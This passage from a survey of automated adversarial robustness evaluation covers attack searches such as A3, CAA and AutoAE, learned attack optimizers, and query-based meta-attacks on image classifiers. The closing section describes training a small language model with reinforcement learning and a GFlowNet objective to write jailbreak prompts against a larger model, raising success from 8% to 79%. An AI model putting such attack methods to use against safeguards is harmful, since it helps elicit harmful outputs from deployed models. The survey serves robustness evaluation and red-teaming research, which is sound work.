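| Randomized image transformations | 22.30 | 12.14 | −10.16 |
| k-Winners-Take-All (bound 4/255) | 19.82 | 11.11 | −8.71 |
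| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training (bound 4/255) | 64.91 | 63.56 | −1.35 |
| The same, with 30 seconds per image | 64.91 | 17.70 | −47.21 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, with a detector | 77.64 | 39.54 | −38.10 |
| The same, with eight attacks in the sequence | 77.64 | 26.87 | −50.77 |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training (bound 8/255) | 5.40 | 2.31 | −3.09 |
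| Energy-based classifier with JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | 15.27 | 5.24 | −10.03 |
| Adversarially trained model with random rotation | 49.53 | 41.99 | −7.54 |
| Energy-based classifier with random rotation | 22.29 | 13.45 | −8.84 |
| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 6.25 | 3.07 | −3.18 |
| Five leading adversarially trained models | 57.14 to 62.80 | 57.16 to 62.79 | −0.08 to +0.02 |

The two largest gains required bigger budgets than the rest. With the standard settings, A3 beat AutoAttack by at least three points on nine models, with a largest gain of 38.10 points. On the other 14, it ranged from 0.68 points better to 0.37 points worse. One would expect A3 to at least roughly match AutoAttack, since its library includes all four of AutoAttack's attacks, although it has to find good settings for them.

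A3 broke the energy-based classifier with JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid by removing both layers from the surrogate model, which cut the real model's robust accuracy to 5.24%. Reverse sigmoid is an extra output layer that distorts gradients. A 50-step APGD attack that handled only the JPEG step, using BPDA with the identity function, left robust accuracy at 84.0%. The same classifier without either layer scored 5.16% under A3, so the added defense gave essentially no protection. AutoAttack measured 15.27% on the defended model, which would have suggested that the defense tripled the classifier's robustness.

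Comparing a defended model with its undefended base in this way can also reveal a doubtful result. Random rotation lowered the adversarially trained model's score from 60.01% to 41.99%, but raised the energy-based classifier's from 5.16% to 13.45%. Either rotation helps that classifier or A3 didn't find the best attack on it, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

On the five leading adversarially trained models, A3 gained almost nothing over AutoAttack. Yao and colleagues give two reasons. First, these models differ from earlier ones in how they were trained, for example with extra data or different weights on the training images, and they have no new component at inference time. That leaves A3 nothing to remove or approximate and no detector to evade, so most of its search space is of no use. Second, the effective attacks that A3 found in its library were all variations of APGD,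 which AutoAttack already runs. The small differences between the two tools' results are therefore weak evidence that the models are as robust as they look, since tools that share their strongest attack will tend to agree whether or not a better one exists.

### Three defenses whose handmade attack was missing from the library

If the library already contains the attack that breaks a defense, the search only has to find it. Yao and colleagues also looked at three defenses for which an expert had built an attack outside the search space.

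Stutz, Hein and Schiele's confidence-calibrated adversarial training (2020) trains a model to have low confidence on adversarial images, so that a detector can reject them. A successful attack must therefore make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Stutz and colleagues built PGD-Conf to do this. It maximizes confidence in a wrong class and backtracks when a step doesn't help. PGD-Conf reduced robust accuracy to 36.9%, and to 31.6% in combination with black-box attacks, while AutoAttack reduced it only to 77.64%.

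A3's library had neither PGD-Conf nor backtracking. Its three-attack sequence ran Square Attack twice, with untargeted and targeted DLR, and then APGD with the hinge loss on probabilities. This loss rewards a large lead in probability for the wrong class, which is nearly what PGD-Conf maximizes, so the search had found the main idea behind the expert's attack. The two Square Attack runs, which are gradient-free, complemented APGD much as in the handmade combination. The sequence reached 39.54%, a little weaker than PGD-Conf alone. With a larger budget of eight attacks, A3 reached 26.87%, better than anything Stutz and colleagues had reported.

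The second defense was k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, at the usual bound of 8/255. The averaging attack by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced its accuracy to 0.16%. Yao and colleagues classify this attack as NES, so they removed NES from the library for the test. A3 then chose Square Attack three times, with three different losses, and reduced accuracy to 2.31%. Like NES, Square Attack doesn't use the model's gradients, so it is a natural substitute against a defense that disrupts them. AutoAttack, which also includes Square Attack, had already reduced accuracy to 5.40%, leaving little room for improvement.

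For the same defense at the smaller bound of 4/255, the library did include NES. But NES is slow, and with the standard limit of one second per image, A3 chose APGD and reported robust accuracy of 63.56%, almost the same as AutoAttack. When Yao and colleagues raised the limit to 30 seconds, A3 chose NES and robust accuracy fell to 17.70%. An evaluator who saw two tools report about 64% would have had little reason to allow thirty times as much computation unless they already suspected that the gradients were misleading, as Tramèr and colleagues did after plotting the loss.

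The third was a detector by Hu, Yu and colleagues (2019) that runs two checks. It rejects an image if random noise changes the model's prediction too much, or if turning the image into an adversarial example takes too many steps. An adversarial image very close to a class boundary tends to fail the first check, and one far beyond the boundary fails the second. Tramèr and colleagues evaded both checks by interpolating between the original image and an adversarial one, which reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

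A3 can't interpolate. It found PGD with the L1 loss, which uses only one class's score, and reached 3.07%. Yao and colleagues explain that this attack works because it is relatively weak and doesn't produce overconfident predictions, so the detector accepts its images. This supports their decision to keep weak attacks in the library, since someone who ranked attacks by their strength on ordinary models would probably have discarded it.

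| Defense | AutoAttack (%) | A3 (%) | Handmade attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 77.64 | 39.54; 26.87 with eight attacks | 36.9; 31.6 with black-box attacks |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training (8/255) | 5.40 | 2.31 (without NES) | 0.16 |
| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 6.25 | 3.07 | 0 |

In all three cases, A3 largely made up for the missing attack by using a related one. But three cases are few, and the library contained close relatives of the missing attacks. The test also wasn't blind, because k-Winners-Take-All and the detector by Hu and colleagues were among the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues had broken, and Yao and colleagues drew on that paper when they assembled the library. The experiments provide good evidence that a program can recombine known techniques, but much less evidence about how it would perform against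 a defense based on a new idea.

### Which parts of A3 matter

Yao and colleagues removed or changed parts of A3 to see what each contributes. They ran most of these tests on the models with a bound of 4/255.

In one experiment, A3 tuned the parameters of four older attacks (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W) while keeping their original losses. Compared with the best result under default settings, the best tuned result lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points on average and by 17.7 points on one defense, an ensemble of several networks. The tuned versions of PGD typically used steps about four times as large as the default, and more than 60 steps instead of 40. Such tuning requires no insight, which suggests that some published defenses looked strong only because nobody had tuned the attack.

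The choice of losses made a difference of about 3 points on average. The attacks that A3 selected used hinge and DLR more often than cross-entropy, even though A3 used cross-entropy to break ties. Yao and colleagues take this as an argument against using cross-entropy by default. Logit matching, which had been very effective against the *Odds are Odd* detector, appeared only once in all the sequences. A3 used it as the second attack on a different detector, in an untargeted form that it wasn't designed for.

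No single BPDA approximation was best everywhere. The table shows robust accuracy under a 50-step APGD attack with each one:

| Approximation | Thermometer encoding (%) | JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid, three models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 18.5 | 9.6, 70.5, 84.0 |
| Convolution with kernel size 1 | 8.9 | 10.3, 70.8, 84.9 |
| Two convolutions with ReLU | 3.7 | 14.9, 74.1, 86.2 |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, which is a strongly non-linear operation, and only the two-layer network could approximate it well. For JPEG compression, as for denoisers, the identity function is a good stand-in, and the trained networks did worse because they overfitted to limited data. An expert who understood both defenses could have predicted which stand-in would work best for each, but A3 finds it by trying all three.

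TPE beat random sampling by only 1.3 points on average, though by 8.0 points on the ensemble defense. Yao and colleagues describe random search as competitive, and it is simpler and easier to run in parallel. These comparisons have different baselines, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that A3's performance depends more on its library than on the method for searching it.

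Adding useless components also did little harm to the search. On eight models, the average robust accuracy was 12.87% under AutoAttack and 9.96% under A3. Yao and colleagues then made A3's search space four times as large by adding four meaningless losses and eight attacks that only pick random points. A3's average rose to 10.30%, then returned to 9.97% when the search tried 96 candidates instead of 64. Halving the initial sample to 50 images gave an average of 10.12%. Results were also stable across three complete runs, with a standard deviation that was usually below 0.2 points and somewhat larger for randomized and gradient-masking defenses.

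This makes it practical to keep adding components, although fake components that always fail are easier to rule out than a real attack that is slow and only sometimes useful. The score doesn't include running time, so A3 can't prefer a fast attack over an equally strong slow one. It only discards attacks that exceed the time limit. Yao and colleagues list this among the tool's weaknesses, and the k-Winners-Take-All result at 4/255 shows how much it can matter.

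A3 also starts its search from scratch on every model, so running it on 24 defenses does not make it any quicker at checking for masked gradients on the next one. Yao and colleagues suggest using meta-learning so that results on earlier models would guide the search on later ones.

Another gap in A3 is that none of the attacks in its library takes a detector into account while changing the image. A3 can adapt to a detector only by running these attacks and keeping those whose images happen to get past it. An expert would put the detector's own criterion into the loss, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the noise term of the *Odds are Odd* detector. A3 cannot do this because its grammar only allows a choice of five basic losses.

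## Searching for attack ensembles, schedules and loss functions

A3 can alter a copy of the defended model to make it easier to attack. Several other searches leave the model unchanged and optimize one part of the attack: which attacks to run and in what order, how many steps to give each, where to start, or which loss to use. Their search spaces are narrower, and most produce an attack that evaluators can reuse on other models without searching again.

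### Why complementarity and order matter

Suppose an evaluator has ten images and three attacks, each of which breaks four of the images:

| Attack | Images it breaks | Steps per image |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| B | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 100 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 25 |

Each of the three attacks alone has a success rate of 40%. A and C together still break only four images, which leaves robust accuracy at 60%. A and B together break eight, which lowers it to 20%. B is therefore the better partner for A, although it takes four times as long as C.

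The order of attacks in an ensemble affects how many steps an evaluation takes, because the evaluator can stop working on an image once one attack has broken it. Suppose attack A takes 20 steps per image, attack B takes 100, and each breaks a different four of ten images. Running A first takes $10 \times 20 + 6 \times 100 = 800$ steps, while running B first takes $10 \times 100 + 6 \times 20 = 1{,}120$. Both orders break the same eight images.

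Order can also change the result if the attacks form a chain, in which each attack starts from the image that the previous one produced. Neither A nor B breaks image 9 alone, but A might move it close enough to a class boundary for B to push it across. Running B before A might not have the same effect.

### Searching for a chain of attacks

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, built a search for such chains, known as CAA. A candidate is a list of attacks, each with its own perturbation bound and number of steps. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, the search found this chain:

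```
(MultiTargeted, bound 8/255,  50 steps)
(MultiTargeted, bound 8/255,  25 steps)
(C&W loss,      bound 8/255, 125 steps)
```

MultiTargeted is a version of PGD that targets each wrong class in turn. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so the whole chain needs $9 \times 50 + 9 \times 25 + 125 = 800$ gradients per image.

The library for this search contains six attacks and a "do nothing" option that allows shorter chains. The bound and the number of steps can each take eight values, so there are $(8 \times 8 \times 7)^3$, or about 90 million, possible chains of three. After each attack, CAA clips or rescales the accumulated change to keep it within the overall bound.

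The search has two objectives, to break as many images as possible and to use few steps. Mao and colleagues combine them into one quantity to minimize:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_x \big[f(s(x)) \neq y\big] + \alpha \sum_{i} t_i .$$

The first term counts the images that the chain $s$ successfully attacks, the second adds up the steps $t_i$ of its attacks, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty per step. The search uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. It starts with 20 random chains. In each of 40 generations, it recombines and randomly changes the better chains to produce ten new ones. Mao and colleagues tested the candidates on 4,000 training images, and the search took three GPU-days.

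Searching separately for each defense lowered robust accuracy by an average of only 0.1 points more than reusing the chain above. This suggests that one search is enough for many similar models, though Mao and colleagues warn that a chain may not work on every defense.

They also compared the chain with an ensemble of MultiTargeted, PGD and C&W, in which each attack starts from the original image. When the chain and the ensemble each used 800 gradients, robust accuracy was 0.2 to 0.9 points lower under the chain on seven defenses. This is some evidence for chaining, but the chain and the ensemble did not contain the same attacks.

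Chaining made a much larger difference in a test with no bound on the perturbation. Two leading defenses in a contest to tell birds from bicycles classified nearly every image correctly under each individual attack in the library. Chains of these attacks, such as adding fog twice and then running a gradient-free attack called SPSA, reduced their accuracy to around zero. This may be partly because changes add up when no bound limits them, so a chain can alter an image far more than any single attack does. Such a success is also harder to verify, because someone has to judge whether the picture still clearly shows a bird.

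*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also uses the name "Composite Adversarial Attack", but for a different method that schedules the order of semantic perturbations, such as changes in hue.

### Building an ensemble greedily

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, went back to attacks that all start from the original image. Their tool, AutoAE, chooses which attacks to include and how many steps each one gets. It starts with an empty ensemble $E$ and repeatedly adds the attack $a$ and step count $t$ with the largest gain per step:

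$$\max_{(a,t)} \; \frac{Q(E + (a,t)) - Q(E)}{t},$$

where $Q$ is the share of images that at least one attack in the ensemble breaks. It stops when nothing improves $Q$ or the next attack would exceed the budget.

In the example above, A gains 2 percentage points per step, C 1.6 and B 0.4, so AutoAE would choose A first. C would then add no further gain, so AutoAE would choose B next.

Independent attacks also reduce the compute needed for the search. AutoAE runs every attack once on the training images, records which images it breaks, and calculates the success rate of any ensemble from these records. CAA can't do this because the starting point of each attack depends on the attacks before it. AutoAE needed about half as many GPU hours as CAA. Liu and colleagues also consider the need to set the weight $\alpha$ a practical weakness of CAA, and AutoAE has no such weight.

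The greedy rule comes with a guarantee, because attacks have diminishing returns: adding an attack to a larger ensemble never breaks more new images than adding it to a smaller one. Let $T$ be the total number of steps in the finished ensemble, $Q^*$ the best success rate that any ensemble from the same library could achieve in $T$ steps, and $\Delta_j$ the gap to $Q^*$ before the $j$-th addition. The best ensemble could close this gap within $T$ steps, so some available attack must close it at a rate of at least $\Delta_j / T$ per step. The greedy rule picks an attack at least that good, and therefore

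$$\Delta_{j+1} \le \Delta_j \Big(1 - \frac{t_j}{T}\Big).$$

Multiplying these factors shows that the final gap is at most $1/e$ of $Q^*$, so AutoAE reaches at least 63% of the best possible success rate. This bound is loose for robustness testing. If the best ensemble broke half of the images, AutoAE could break fewer than a third and still satisfy it. The bound also applies only to the model and images used to build the ensemble.

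Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and one for $\ell_2$ attacks, each on a single older adversarially trained model and with a budget of 1,000 steps. They then ran these ensembles unchanged on 45 leading defenses from the public leaderboard RobustBench. AutoAE matched or beat both AutoAttack and CAA on all but one, and on 29 it found a lower robust accuracy than any previously reported. Of the 13 defenses with CAA results, AutoAE did better on nine and equally well on three, even though CAA had searched separately for each defense. Chaining attacks, as CAA does, therefore seems unnecessary when the perturbation is bounded.

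One result needs independent confirmation. Liu and colleagues also built an ensemble specifically for the top CIFAR-10 defense and reported 46.3% robust accuracy, compared with 66.53% for their general ensemble. The special ensemble consists of four standard attacks, and Liu and colleagues don't explain how these could lower accuracy by another 20 points.

### Learning where to start and which images to drop

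Adaptive Auto Attack, from the CVPR 2022 paper *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, has a similar name to A3 but runs a single attack, PGD with the hinge loss, rather than searching over attacks. It learns during the run how to allocate its steps.

PGD often restarts several times from different points. One way to choose these points is to give each class a random weight between −1 and 1, then move the image to increase the weighted sum of its logits. On 11 defended models, the weights that led to successful attacks followed a pattern specific to each model. On some models, even starting by raising the correct class's logit helped, which the paper attributes to possible gradient masking. The CVPR method therefore uses random weights in the first run, records the ones that worked, and favors weights with the same signs in later runs.

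It also stops attacking hard images. Before each restart, it ranks the images by loss and drops those furthest from being misclassified. The share it drops grows by ten percentage points per restart up to 90%, then more slowly to 97%. The remaining images get more steps. Dropped images count as robust, so this can overestimate a model's robustness but never underestimate it.

The starting direction made little difference on most models but a large difference on a few. For a defense called Interpolation, robust accuracy was 42.52% with random weights, 40.01% with learned weights and 55.47% with the learned direction deliberately reversed. An evaluator who started in the reversed direction would have overstated this model's robustness by about 15 points.

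### Searching for the loss function

A3 chooses from a fixed list of losses, but Xia, Li and Li (2021) generate new ones automatically in *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*. Their tool, AutoLoss-AR, represents each loss as a tree. The leaves can be the logits $p$, the correct label $q$ or the constants 0 and 1, and the branches can be any of 12 operations, such as addition, multiplication, exponential, maximum and softmax (which turns logits into probabilities).

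A genetic algorithm evolves 100 trees over 50 generations by exchanging branches between them and changing parts at random. A tree's score is the share of 1,000 images that the model misclassifies after ten steps of PGD with the loss the tree represents. A formula that produces invalid numbers scores zero.

On ten adversarially trained models, the best loss found by search lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 points more than the best handmade loss. The search is not very reliable, though. Across 15 runs on each of six models, it beat the handmade losses in 65 of 90, or 72%.

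Xia and colleagues then simplified five of the losses and tested them on seven models that the search had not used. In 207 of 210 tests, they did better than the handmade ones. One of the five is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\max\big(\operatorname{softmax}(p + 2\operatorname{softmax}(5p))\big)\Big).$$

The correct label $q$ doesn't appear in this formula, so the attack lowers the model's confidence in whichever class it ranks highest until another class overtakes it. Two more of the five formulas omit the label. Lowering confidence this way works on a plain classifier but would probably fail against a detector that rejects low-confidence images, which the fitness test never checked.

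Xia and colleagues plotted the losses around one image for a single model. They suggest that the new losses work better because they follow the true error more closely near that image and because PGD can maximize them more easily. With only one model, the plots illustrate these explanations but don't test them.

### Where these searches help

The table compares the four methods with AutoAttack, mostly on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with a bound of 8/255. A negative number means the method found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack.

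| Method | Models | Difference from AutoAttack (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, the same chain for all models | 5 | −0.07 to −0.57 | 800 gradients per image, compared with 4,850 |
| AutoAE | 20 | −0.01 to −0.46; smaller than 0.1 on 17 models | at most 1,000 steps per image |
| The CVPR method | 47 | −0.1 on average | 5.4 times fewer backward passes, 10.4 times fewer forward passes |
| Best of five searched losses | 6 | +0.21 to +0.94 | 100 steps per image |

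The last row combines Xia and colleagues' results with the AutoAttack scores in the CVPR paper, because they compared their losses only with other single losses. A searched loss gets close to AutoAttack with a small fraction of the computation but doesn't replace it.

A difference of 0.1 points is ten images in a test set of 10,000, too few to change anyone's view of a defense. Gradients work well on these models, so the strong attacks in every library break nearly the same images, as A and C do in the example, and the main benefit of searching is speed.

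Some of that speed comes from leaving out Square Attack. On a model with 65.88% robust accuracy, Square Attack's 5,000 queries for each surviving image account for about 33 million of AutoAttack's 51 million forward passes. CAA's chain, AutoAE's library and the CVPR method contain no gradient-free attack. The omission makes no difference on adversarially trained models, but on the k-Winners-Take-All model, Square Attack caused most of the drop in accuracy under AutoAttack. Using a faster substitute on a new kind of defense therefore removes a safeguard against overestimating its robustness.

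The gains are larger where the standard attacks leave more room for improvement. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, CAA's reused chain beat AutoAttack by 1.7 and 2.1 points on two models under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, though Mao and colleagues used only 1,000 test images. AutoAE gained 0.2 to 1.4 points on five ImageNet models. Ordinary PGD overestimates robust accuracy by 18 to 30 points compared with AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 defenses, including Interpolation. On these defenses, the CVPR method gained 0.2 to 0.3 points but needed only about a third fewer backward passes, so the reduction is smaller on models that are harder to evaluate.

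Later work continued to improve individual parts. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) and *HO-FMN* (2024) take an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation and make its loss, optimizer and step schedule interchangeable, so that a program can tune them. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds ensembles of such minimum-norm attacks for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, and tests them on 13 models that were not among the 17 used for training. Knowing the smallest perturbation for each image gives the robust accuracy at every perturbation bound, so a single evaluation can cover all the bounds.

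People have also kept finding better losses by hand. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) measures how far the wrong class leads the correct one in probabilities instead of logits, and reports that this beats the best previous single attacks. A3 could already select a similar loss in 2021, a hinge loss on probabilities.

None of these methods has replaced AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as RobustBench's standard tool. One likely reason is that leaderboard scores must be comparable, so changing the attack would mean re-evaluating more than a hundred models, which is hardly worth doing for an improvement of a tenth of a point.

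## Attack optimizers that are trained instead of written

Most of the gradient attacks in these searches use the same hand-written rule, which moves each pixel up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Several research groups have replaced this rule with a small neural network that they trained on many attack problems. Others train whole attackers, including language models that write jailbreaks, by rewarding successful attacks. Training takes a lot of computation up front, so it is worthwhile mainly if the trained attacker also works on defenses it was not trained on.

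### A learned update rule

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, g_t\big), \qquad (g_t,\, h_{t+1}) = m_\phi\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y),\, h_t\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ and the step size $\alpha$ are the same as in PGD. The network $m_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, takes the current gradient and a hidden state $h_t$, which carries information from earlier steps. It returns a direction $g_t$ and a new hidden state. PGD is the special case in which $g_t$ is the sign of the gradient and there is no hidden state.

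The same small network runs separately on every pixel value and keeps a separate hidden state for each. Sharing one network keeps the number of weights low. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (Xiong and Hsieh, 2020) trains a network with only 120 weights.

Here is one step of a toy version with a single hidden number per pixel and made-up weights:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(\nabla + 0.8\,h_t), \qquad g_t = \tanh(2\,h_{t+1}).$$

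The function $\tanh$ squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The step size is 2 and the bound is 8, both on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the pixel so far | +7 | −3 |
| Current gradient | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Hidden state from earlier steps | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| **PGD:** move | +2 | +2 |
| Total change after projection | +8 (from +9) | −1 |
| **Learned rule:** new hidden state | 0.753 | −0.217 |
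| Move | +1.81 | −0.82 |
| Total change after projection | +8 (from +8.81) | −3.82 |

PGD moves pixel B up because its current gradient is positive, while the learned rule moves it down because the earlier gradients were negative and the current one is weak. This toy network behaves much like momentum, a standard technique that people also add to PGD by hand, but training can find other rules if they work better.

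To train the network, one runs the attack for $T$ steps and adjusts $\phi$ to increase

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{f,(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, L\big(f(x^t),y\big)\Big],$$

the average loss over a set of defended models $f$ and images $x$. Only the final image matters for the attack, but counting the loss at every step tells the network which early moves helped. Xiong and Hsieh set $w_t = t$, so later steps count more.

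The derivative of $J$ has to pass back through every step, including the projection, which can block it. If a small change in $\phi$ changed pixel A's move from 1.81 to 1.80, the projected result would still be +8, so the derivative is zero and the network learns nothing from this pixel. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the projection as the identity function in the backward pass, the same trick BPDA uses on defenses. They also subtract a penalty, $\lambda\|g_t - \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)\|_2^2$, to keep the learned direction close to PGD's. Training converged faster with this penalty and produced a stronger attack.

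### Learning to attack while training the defense

Adversarial training runs an attack on every image in every pass through the training data, so a faster attack saves a lot of computation. All these attacks also target the same classifier, which makes it easier for a network to learn what they have in common.

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) trains a convolutional network to perturb images while training the classifier to resist the perturbations. One version of the attacker takes only the image as input, a second also takes the gradient, and a third takes two gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained against the image-only attacker had 0.01% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The classifiers trained against the second and third attackers had 51.17% and 54.32%, compared with 47.04% for the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues.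 Training against these attackers took 618 and 805 seconds per epoch, compared with 1,311 seconds for PGD training.

The two-step attacker reduced its own classifier's accuracy to 52.71%, lower than 20 steps of PGD did and close to the 52.12% that 100 steps reached. This is a strong result for two steps, although the attacker and the classifier had trained together. The defense may also be hard to reproduce. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the reported results of what appears to be an earlier version of the method, without access to the original code, and failed.

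Xiong and Hsieh trained their 120-weight network together with a CIFAR-10 classifier, then used the network to attack other classifiers with the same architecture. The table shows robust accuracy in percent. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. L2LDA is an earlier defense whose learned attacker has about 500,000 weights.

| Classifier | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Learned, 10 steps | Learned, 40 steps | C&W, 100 steps |
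|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 42.32 | 40.75 | 41.07 | 40.70 | 42.26 |
| TRADES | 48.83 | 48.30 | 48.38 | 48.27 | 45.94 |
| L2LDA | 35.49 | 34.27 | 34.54 | 34.19 | 35.31 |
| Training with the learned optimizer | 44.98 | 42.89 | 43.21 | 42.89 | 43.67 |

Forty steps of the learned optimizer do about as well as 100 steps of PGD, and ten come close, so the main gain is speed. On the TRADES model, however, C&W reached a much lower accuracy than either attack, largely because it maximizes a different loss. An evaluator who had worked only on a better optimizer for cross-entropy would have overestimated this model's robustness by more than two points.

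As a defense, training with the learned optimizer instead of PGD raised the lowest accuracy under any attack in the table from 40.70% to 42.89%. It also roughly doubled the training time per pass, whereas Jiang and colleagues had reduced it. The difference comes mostly from the number of steps, since Xiong and Hsieh still ran ten per image, but they also had to train the optimizer.

### Training for transfer to unseen defenses

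An evaluator would rather not train a new optimizer for every defense. Yang and colleagues designed Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA) to avoid this. In each round of training, MAMA divides its training defenses into a larger group $\hat{F}$ and a held-out group $\bar{F}$. It computes the weights that one training step on $\hat{F}$ would produce, and asks how well these would work on $\bar{F}$:

$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi;\hat{F}) + \mu\, J\big(\phi + \beta\nabla_\phi J(\phi;\hat{F});\,\bar{F}\big).$$

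Here $\beta$ is the size of the training step and $\mu$ is the weight given to the held-out group. The second term favors changes that also help on defenses the step did not use.

They trained MAMA on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with three in $\hat{F}$ and one in $\bar{F}$ at a time, and tested it on these and eight others. For the test, they combined MAMA with output diversified initialization (ODI), which starts each run by pushing the logits in a random direction. Both MAMA and ordinary ODI used 100 steps and 20 restarts, so the comparison with ODI isolates the effect of the learned update. The table shows how many percentage points lower robust accuracy was under MAMA.

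| Tested on | Compared with AutoAttack | Compared with ODI |
|---|---|---|
| The four training defenses | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Eight new CIFAR-10 defenses | 0.04 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Three CIFAR-100 models | 0.01 to 0.04 | – |
| Two ImageNet models | 0.00 to 0.05 | – |

MAMA's improvement was no smaller on new CIFAR-10 defenses than on those it was trained on. Optimizers trained separately for each defense did no better than MAMA, with differences of at most 0.03 points. But MAMA beat ODI by an average of about 0.12 points, or twelve images out of 10,000. Its largest gain over AutoAttack was 0.40 points, of which ODI alone accounted for 0.28.

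A smaller experiment with 20 steps is less favorable. On two models, Pre-Training and FastAT, ordinary PGD left robust accuracy at 56.77% and 46.69%. Optimizers trained on these same models lowered it to 56.63% and 46.54%. Optimizers transferred from other defenses without the MAMA procedure left about 56.8% and 46.8%, making them slightly weaker attacks than PGD. With the procedure, they matched PGD to within 0.03 percentage points. This comparison combines two separate experiments that appear to use the same loss. It suggests that most of the small gain from training disappeared on a new model.

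### Attacks that can only query the model

A black-box attacker has no gradient to give to a learned optimizer and has to estimate it from the model's answers. The simplest method changes one pixel value at a time by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is the direction of pixel value $i$. This takes two queries per pixel value, or more than 20,000 for one gradient of a small photograph from the tiny-ImageNet dataset. Learning can help a lot here, because gradients for the same image tend to be similar across models.

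Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the gradient from the image alone. They collected images and true gradients from several classifiers to which they had full access. In each round, training starts from shared weights $\theta$ and adapts them to each of $n$ classifiers, which gives weights $\theta'_1, \dots, \theta'_n$. The shared weights then move towards the average of these:

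$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta'_i - \theta).$$

The training is meant to produce a network that can adapt to a new classifier from a few examples. During the attack, the network predicts most gradients without any queries. At regular intervals, the attacker queries the classifier about only the pixel values with the largest predicted gradients and uses the results to correct the network.

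For CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues trained the attack on VGG13, VGG16 and GoogleNet classifiers and tested it on a ResNet18. For tiny-ImageNet, they trained on VGG13, VGG16 and ResNet18 and attacked VGG19 and ResNet34. They report success rates and perturbation sizes comparable to those of handmade query attacks such as ZOO and Bandits, with far fewer queries. These experiments test transfer between standard architectures, so they do not show how the attack would perform on a defended model.

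In *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle* (2019), Ruan, Xiong and colleagues keep the estimated gradient but train two recurrent networks, one to control how the random query directions are sampled and one to turn the estimate into an update. In tests that removed one network at a time, each improved the attack's speed, its final result or both. Ruan and colleagues also warn that attacking classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of CIFAR-10 photographs leads to rather different optimization problems, though the tasks look the same, so even a change of dataset can be a hard test of transfer. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) extends the idea to random search, the family of attacks that includes Square Attack.

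### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attack on a language model has no loss that rises smoothly from step to step. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and an evaluator judges the reply. Reinforcement learning can train an attacker on such judgements alone. The attacker is a policy $\pi_\phi$, which assigns a probability to every possible prompt, and training makes prompts with a high reward more likely. For a batch of $n$ prompts $p_i$ with rewards $R_i$ and average reward $\bar{R}$, a basic version of the update follows

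$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \bar{R})\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(p_i).$$

If every prompt fails and earns zero, every term in the policy's update is zero and the policy learns nothing. If the untrained attacker succeeds 8% of the time, a batch of 64 prompts has only a 0.5% chance of containing no success. Against a defense that stops all but one prompt in 10,000, that chance is 99.4%, so nearly all the computation is wasted. Training is therefore hardest against the defenses for which a stronger attack is most needed. A graded reward helps only if some failures score higher than others, which they don't when the target gives the same refusal every time.

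In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) train a small language model, Qwen3-1.7b, to write whole prompts that attack a larger one, Gemma3-4b. The reward is a classifier's score of how harmful the replies are. They first fine-tuned the attacker on about 3,000 example attacks, after which 8% of its prompts succeeded. They then used a generative flow network (GFlowNet) objective, which trains the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one kind of successful prompt, whereas with this objective the attacker continues to produce weaker ones too. After a final round of fine-tuning on high-reward prompts, the success rate was 79%, and the prompts were also less alike.

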